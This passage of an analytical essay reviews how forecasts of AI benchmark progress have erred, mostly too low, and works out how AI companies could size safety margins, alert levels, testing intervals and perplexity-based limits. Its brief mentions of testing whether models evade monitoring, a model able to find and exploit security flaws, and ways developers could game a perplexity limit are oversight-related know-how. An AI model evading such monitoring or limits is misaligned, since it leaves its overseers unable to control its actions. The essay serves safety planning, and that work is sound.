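The same habit makes forecasts too low in the first half of the curve and too high in the second. If it explains the actual errors, forecasters should have underestimated progress mostly on benchmarks where scores were still low.

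To some extent, forecasts were too low when the starting score was low and too high when it was high. The MATH record was 6.9% before the worst one-year error in the table, which was an underestimate, and the FrontierMath record was 2% when the early survey respondents gave a median about 30 points too low. Forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, which began at 35% and 24.5%, were also too low. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which began above 50%, were too high, as was Metaculus' one-year forecast for MATH after Minerva. The exceptions are the 2022 forecasts for MMLU, which were too low although the record was already 67.5%, and the forecasts for FrontierMath after o3, which were too high although they started from 24% or less.

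Knowing about the S-shape didn't always help forecasters. The survey respondents who expected SWE-bench Verified to climb steeply had the shape roughly right but misjudged how quickly the score would rise.

### Doubts about a faster trend

When progress speeds up, a forecaster has to decide whether the new pace will last. In 2025, Todd assumed a pace between the old and new ones, and the resulting forecast was too low. Many of the panel's experts seem to have had stronger doubts that the faster pace would last. Murphy and colleagues report that in the first survey, the experts on average gave a 28% chance that AI's abilities in 2030 would be close to those of 2025, and a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress.

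These doubts were reasonable. Steinhardt assumed progress would slow after Minerva's jump, and his forecast was nearly right. People who expected progress to continue at the same pace after o3's jump forecast too high. Slower gains often follow sudden ones, partly because people are most likely to notice a trend just after an unusually good spell.

The faster pace did last through 2025 and much of 2026. It made forecasts wrong on several benchmarks, but it is one event, so it can't show that people generally discount new trends too heavily. To show that, we'd need to look at several separate accelerations, including some that faded.

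### Intervals that are too narrow

Most people give intervals that are too narrow, whatever the subject. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed more than 13,000 forecasts of stock-market returns by senior finance executives, whose 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that people's intervals for factual questions were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

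Early forecasts about AI show the same fault. Half of Dillon's sixteen numerical results should have fallen between the forecast quartiles, but only two did. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would capture two or fewer about once in 480 tries. The misses fell above and below the quartiles in almost equal numbers, as expected when forecast ranges are too narrow.

Prieto also found that when the Metaculus tournament's forecasts were too high, the result fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With a calibrated crowd, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. On average, the tournament's forecasts gave the actual result about 1.6 times the probability that a flat guess over the whole range would have, compared with 4.5 times for all numerical questions on Metaculus. A Metaculus employee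 called this comparison unfair because many of the AI questions closed over a year before their results, which is unusual on the site.

Narrow intervals explain why results so often seemed nearly impossible, but not why forecasts would miss more often in one direction. In both of the serious misses in 2021, the result was higher than forecast. The AI 2025 survey's 80% intervals contained the benchmark results 81% of the time, so at least some forecasters had learned to make their intervals wide enough, or had always known how.

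### Old forecasts and low effort

When the top score on a benchmark keeps rising, a forecast that nobody has updated will usually be too low. This probably contributed to Hypermind's second miss on MMLU and to the superforecasters' first forecast on MATH being too low. Forecasters who put in little effort also tend to guess too low if they don't look up the latest score.

But more effort doesn't reliably remove the error. Minerva surprised even the well-paid Samotsvety forecasters, and the panel's experts made forecasts that were too low on both LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath, despite the time they spent on each survey. In the Metaculus tournament, which offered prize money, Prieto found no relationship between accuracy and the number of people forecasting a question. Each question already had 25 to 100 forecasters, though, and adding more may make little difference at that size.

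No single explanation covers all the cases. Old or low starting figures and straight-line thinking together account for most of the large underestimates up to the end of 2024. Doubts about the faster trend better explain the panel's forecasts from 2025, since the experts knew the current score and still expected a lower score for 2027 than a straight-line projection would have given.

### Superforecasters, experts and enthusiasts

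Superforecasters gave lower forecasts than experts on every AI benchmark in the 2022 tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws the general conclusion from Steinhardt's reviews that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin. Their expectations in the first year were known mostly from conversations, and the second year's formal forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from tournament experts whose questions weren't yet due to resolve.

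Superforecasters have a plausible disadvantage. Murphy and colleagues explain that most of their superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical tournament. Expecting little change often works well in geopolitics, but it leads forecasters to underestimate benchmark records. Yet in the panel, the superforecasters' forecasts have been close to the experts', and slightly higher on the length of task AI can finish.

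Superforecasters expected faster AI progress in forecasting, their own profession, than the other groups did. ForecastBench compares AI systems with skilled human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster in the panel's fifth survey expected AI to surpass superforecasters on it by 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that test by July 2026. Matching them isn't the same as surpassing the best, so the 2028 forecast may still prove about right. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

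Another test is due in 2030, the deadline for a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the superforecasters' estimate as 1% and the experts' as 9%. A yes would therefore favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would be only very weak evidence for the superforecasters'.

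People who expect fast AI progress overall haven't been clearly better or worse at predicting benchmark results. In the AI 2025 survey, Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's benchmark forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Some people expect AI to take decades to match human workers because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters, and they can still predict rapid gains on benchmarks.

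*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes regular tournaments on questions six months to two years ahead, so that forecasters who do well can get more weight on longer-range questions. That seems sensible, but two or three benchmarks are too few to tell which forecasters are good. In August 2022, the same Hypermind crowd made arguably the best MATH forecast and clearly the worst MMLU forecast.

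### Distance and subject

Underestimation grows the further ahead people forecast, as the Metaculus crowd's MATH forecasts from July 2022 show. A small error about the yearly pace adds up. Someone who expects a gain of 1.0 in log-odds a year when the real gain is 1.5 will be 0.5 too low after one year and 1.5 too low after three. But an overestimate of the pace would add up in the same way, and every forecast in the table for more than a year ahead was about mathematics.

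Prieto found that accuracy in the Metaculus tournament didn't depend on whether the result was a few months or about two years away. This is consistent with the pattern in the table, because forecasters score better on his measure if they widen their intervals on distant questions, and more than half of his questions weren't about benchmarks.

Mathematics has the strongest record of underestimation. Forecasts were far too low for MATH in 2022 and beyond, for olympiad gold, and for the solution of a famous open problem. But there were also good one-year forecasts for MATH in 2023, and forecasts for FrontierMath in 2025 that were far too high. Most of the panel's experts expected too little progress, even though some had pointed out that mathematics suits AI training well.

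The evidence of asymmetry is moderate for hacking exercises, everyday computer tasks and the MMLU exams, where the errors were mostly smaller or confined to one group of forecasters. The evidence for programming is mixed, because forecasts were too low for competition problems and too high for fixing real software, although the competition set had only fifteen hard problems. Forecasts for the two vision benchmarks of 2021 showed no asymmetry.

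Outside benchmarks, the direction of the error depends on what people were forecasting. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI companies' revenue. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July. Forecasters overestimated the number of new research papers, growth in computing power, public concern about AI and beginners' success in the laboratory.

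## Setting a safety margin when past forecasts were often too low

Benchmark forecasts made a year or less in advance were only slightly too low on average, but a few were far too low. The right safety margin depends mostly on how much weight one gives those few.

### What companies and the EU require

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a numerical margin. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and to keep a sixfold buffer. The tests were meant to give warning while a model still had at most a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development if it couldn't put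 adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic replaced the buffer after about a year, in October 2024, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. It also lengthened the testing interval to six months, because the three-month schedule had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might later need quantitative predictions.

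Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has no numerical buffer and no testing interval tied to compute. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and its riskiest internal ones. If it decides that an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. It no longer tries to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

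A forecast can still trigger one of the policy's thresholds, the one for automated AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. That means two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic doesn't specify how likely the speed-up must be to count as expected. Someone who acts on a 10% chance will act much earlier than someone who waits until the speed-up is more likely than not, and a forecaster who habitually underestimates progress will act later still.

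Under its Frontier Safety Framework (2025), Google DeepMind sets an alert level for its tests that should flag when a model may reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up so much that the gap between the alert level and the dangerous capability looks too small, the company can test more often or change the alert level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) ties safeguards to the capability OpenAI finds in its tests. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development.

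The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to using the forecasting record. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have reached so far, and they can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must also keep a safety margin, of a size they choose, that allows for capability gains after an assessment and for the accuracy of similar past assessments.

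### Which quantile to plan for

Suppose a company builds safeguards that can handle a benchmark score of *q*. If the actual score turns out higher, each point of shortfall costs *U*. If it turns out lower, each point of unneeded protection costs *O*. Raising *q* by one point saves *U* if the score lands above *q* and wastes *O* if it lands below. Writing *F*(*q*) for the probability of a score below *q*, raising *q* is worth it as long as

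*U* × (1 − *F*(*q*)) > *O* × *F*(*q*).

The two sides are equal when *F*(*q*) = *U* / (*U* + *O*), so the company should plan for that quantile. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

| Cost of a shortfall compared with unneeded protection | Quantile to plan for |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th |
| 4 to 1 | 80th |
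| 9 to 1 | 90th |
| 19 to 1 | 95th |
| 99 to 1 | 99th |

Some safeguards are either on or off. For these, let *U* be the total loss from lacking them when the company needs them, and *O* the total loss from having them when it doesn't. The company should switch them on once the probability of needing them exceeds *O* / (*U* + *O*). If *U* is 19 times *O*, that threshold is 5%, which the company reaches when the 95th percentile of the forecast reaches the dangerous score.

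The formula assumes that a shortfall of 20 points does exactly twice as much harm as one of 10. If large shortfalls are disproportionately harmful, for example because one could lead to an epidemic, the company should plan for a higher percentile. The formula also assumes that the same party bears both the harm and the expense of safeguards. A company pays for its own safeguards, but other people bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. If the full ratio of harm to expense is 19 to 1 and the company bears a tenth of the harm, its own ratio is 1.9 to 1, and acting in its own interest it would plan for about the 66th percentile.

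The formula also needs a calibrated forecast. Suppose scores exceed a forecaster's stated 95th percentile 30% of the time. At a ratio of 19 to 1, one more point of protection above that percentile would avoid 0.30 × 19 = 5.7 in expected harm and waste only 0.70 × 1 = 0.7. A company that followed the formula would stop at the stated 95th percentile, which is far too early.

People will disagree about the ratio, often by a factor of ten or more. Raising it from 19:1 to 190:1 moves the answer only from the 95th percentile to the 99.5th. Most surveys don't ask for quantiles that high, so a planner usually has a median and has to get the upper quantile from somewhere else.

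### Correcting a forecast with past errors

The record of past errors is one source for the upper quantile. Suppose the median forecast for next year's score is 50%, and safeguards are required once the score reaches 80%. In log-odds, 50% is 0 and 80% is 1.39, so the forecast would have to be too low by 1.39 for the score to reach 80%. The table adds several past errors to the median and converts the results back to percentages.

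| Past error | Size in log-odds | Corrected score | Safeguards due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 forecasts up to a year ahead | 0.2 | 55% | no |
| Largest underestimate in the AI 2025 survey (Cybench) | 1.03 | 74% | no |
| Largest underestimate up to a year ahead (MATH, 2022) | 1.94 | 87% | yes |
| Largest underestimate further ahead (MATH, 2025) | 2.82 | 94% | yes |

Whether the company has to act now therefore depends on which record it uses. Its planners will wait if they consider the 2021 contest out of date rather than a fair sample of what can happen.

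Each correction corresponds roughly to a quantile. If the next error comes from the same process as the *n* past errors, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding the largest of them. The survey had four benchmarks with percentage scores, so the next error would exceed its largest underestimate one time in five. That makes 74% about an 80th percentile, which suits a case where an underestimate is four times as harmful as an overestimate of the same size. With 18 forecasts the chance is one in 19, so 87% is about a 95th percentile, which suits a case where an underestimate is 18 times as harmful.

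The two corrections estimate different quantiles, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The survey alone has too few past errors to give a 95th percentile, which requires at least 19 with this method.

The 18 forecasts cover only 11 separate results, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent forecasts would be. With 11 independent errors, the largest would be at about the 92nd percentile of forecast errors. The method also assumes that whoever makes the next forecast is comparable to a poorly paid crowd facing a new benchmark in 2021.

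Counting past misses gives a similar answer. Only one of the 18 forecasts was too low by more than 1.39, or two if Todd's figure of 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is right. That puts the chance of reaching 80% at roughly 6% to 11%. At 6%, safeguards are due now if lacking them would be at least 17 times as bad as having them too early. At 11%, they are due now if lacking them would be at least 8 times as bad.

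The corrected 87% is an upper limit for planning, not a new best guess. Adding 1.94 to a forecaster's own 95th percentile allows for the same surprise twice. Anyone who only wants a better median should add the typical error of 0.2, which barely changes the median.

### Shorter horizons and more frequent tests

Instead of keeping a wide margin, a company could forecast only a few months ahead, since errors tend to grow the further ahead one forecasts. But the forecast has to cover at least the time needed to build the safeguards. If better security takes a year to install, a three-month forecast comes nine months too late.

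Testing more often has a similar limit. Between one test and the next, a model's successors can improve unnoticed, and they keep improving while the company builds its safeguards. The alert level therefore has to be lower than the danger level by at least

yearly growth × (testing interval + building time), with both times in years.

The next table gives the alert level for a danger level of 80% and safeguards that take six months to build.

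| Growth per year in log-odds | Tests every six months | Tests every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 47% | 63% |
| 3.0 | 17% | 41% |

At the slower pace, monthly tests let the company set its alert level at a score of 63% instead of 47%. But if growth doubles without anyone noticing, both levels are much too high. The alert level is also a safety margin, and setting it requires a forecast of the growth rate.

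All of this assumes steady growth. Minerva raised the MATH record by 2.6 in log-odds in one step, with no record-setting model in between to test. For a jump of that size to end at 80%, the previous model would have scored 23%, so the alarm threshold would have to be 23% or lower, even if the safeguards took no time to build. Developers can test a model while it is still in training, which splits some jumps into smaller steps. But Minerva's majority vote added 17 points without any training, and testers would have missed that gain unless they had thought to try it.

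In 2026, OpenAI got a late warning about its unreleased model Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

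OpenAI discovered this before release, as its framework intends, but the model already existed, and Critical models need safeguards during development. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training. It did so partly because of Astra and partly because it was dealing with a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When a safety margin turns out to be too small, a company can fall back on a pause, but only if it notices the problem in time and is willing to stop.

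Outsiders who forecast from published scores start from a figure that is already too low, because developers publish results some time after running the tests. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers its models up to 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. In Anthropic's report, an internal model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

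Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period as a safety margin. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. The wait helps with jumps in capability because it begins after training, when the company can measure what the model can do. It doesn't help if the safeguards take longer to build than the wait, or if the tests miss the dangerous capability.

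### Trends as a check

Extending a trend is an easy way to check a forecast. When a forecast is well below the trend, as the panel's was for FrontierMath in 2027, it is reasonable to ask the forecasters why they expect progress to slow, and to plan for the trend if they have no good answer.

The check fails when the trend changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the gain over the next two years. Epoch AI links the difference to reasoning models, which have raised the index by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

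Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI mostly assume progress comes from pretraining larger models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Progress of this kind follows regular scaling laws, so governments could roughly predict each advance. Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to reasoning instead.

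Progress in pretraining then sped up. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

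A trend line drawn in January 2026 would have missed nearly all of this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The break in the trend may be partly an artefact, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

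### Triggers tied to a measured score

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published those figures to support a different approach that doesn't require forecasting a date. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure equivalent to pretraining loss, and agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects models to gain major new abilities once the loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him admitting that he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

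A limit like this could work even if every forecast of specific abilities were wrong, but companies would have to check it often. At the old pace, OpenAI's loss would have taken about eleven months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new pace it takes less than seven weeks, so if a company tested every three months, the entire drop could happen between two tests.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it can give an early warning before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies reward a model for good answers. But loss doesn't reflect anything the model learns at that stage. Faisal gives the figures he used, with scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

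| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A safety margin needs the upper bound, so a company can use loss to tell that safeguards are already due, but not that it can safely wait.

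He prefers to combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they come later, because a company can apply them only to a model it has already trained.

A shared limit on perplexity also has practical problems. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict, so they would appear closer to the limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Developers could also manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that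 letter.

Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, a company could apply all the methods it had saved up, which could cause the kind of dangerous jump in capability that the trigger was meant to prevent. They still favour a limit, because even a temporary delay gains time and companies could improve the rules later, but they would also like to restrict research on better pretraining methods.

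### The case against wide margins

Wide safety margins require more money and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. If a company plans for the 95th percentile and its forecast is well calibrated, then 19 times out of 20 it will have spent such resources on stronger safeguards than it needed. After that many false alarms, staff and customers may stop taking warnings seriously.

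Most of these alarms would be early rather than simply false, though. Benchmark records don't fall, so a score that isn't reached this year may well be reached next year. In the worked example, the median forecast was 50% and the danger level 80%. If the score grows from there by 1.5 in log-odds a year, it will pass 80% about eleven months after the forecast date. A company that acted on the upper limit would have had safeguards in place about eleven months early, which is far less wasteful than safeguards that are never needed. This argument is weaker if a benchmark stalls, as SWE-bench Verified did just short of the score forecasters expected.

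Competition makes a wide margin harder to justify. Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitments in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor close to one can show strong safety measures. The competitive argument is a serious one against a wide margin at a single company, and the best one for shared limits. It doesn't change which quantile would be right for society as a whole, because a company's reasons for being unprepared don't reduce the harm to other people.

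Anthropic's other objection was that nobody could calculate the right buffer. That is true, but a company that states no buffer still relies on whatever distance its staff consider comfortable. Anthropic also defended the change in 2024 by pointing to smooth progress. By February 2026, it reported that it was becoming harder to say confidently that its models had not crossed the threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it wanted. In those conditions, a rough number is more useful than none, because other people can check afterwards whether it was large enough.

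A correction can also do harm if forecasters have already corrected themselves. The Metaculus forecasters who answered after o3's jump gave a median of 65.7% for FrontierMath in 2025. Adding either 1.03 or 1.94 would have raised that forecast above 80%, and safeguards due at that score would have seemed urgent. The actual score was well below 80%, even after allowing for the faulty problems.

A planner can reduce this risk by using only the recent errors of the same or similar forecasters, and by asking them whether they have already adjusted for past surprises. Even forecasters who know about past misses may still forecast too low. The panel's experts made their forecasts in mid-2025, after several years of well-known misses in mathematics, and a model passed their median forecast for the end of 2027 more than a year early.

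The most serious objection is that benchmark scores may have little to do with harm. METR (2026) warns that agents may solve many textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods at leading companies. Even measures of practical help differ. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model increased its staff's code output eightfold, while estimates of the productivity gain, based on people's own judgement, range from about twofold to fourfold. In biology, AI matched the best virologists on a test years before most forecasters expected, but gave beginners no clear advantage in a laboratory. A margin of 20 points on a test could therefore be far too wide or far too narrow for the danger it represents.

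Companies can measure the danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations similar to the laboratory trial with beginners. But such trials are slow, so a company that waits for the results must correctly forecast its own progress during that time.

The company can still use a benchmark forecast to decide when to start each precaution. The cost formula gives each one its own threshold, because some precautions do more harm than others if they turn out to be unnecessary. Running a trial or preparing safeguards without switching them on does little harm compared with being unprepared, perhaps 1 to 99, so it is worth doing once there is a 1% chance of needing them. Blocking legitimate users does more harm, and at a ratio of 1 to 4 the company should wait until the chance reaches 20%. In the worked example the chance was 6% to 11%, so the company would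 start the trial and prepare the safeguards now, but not restrict its users yet.
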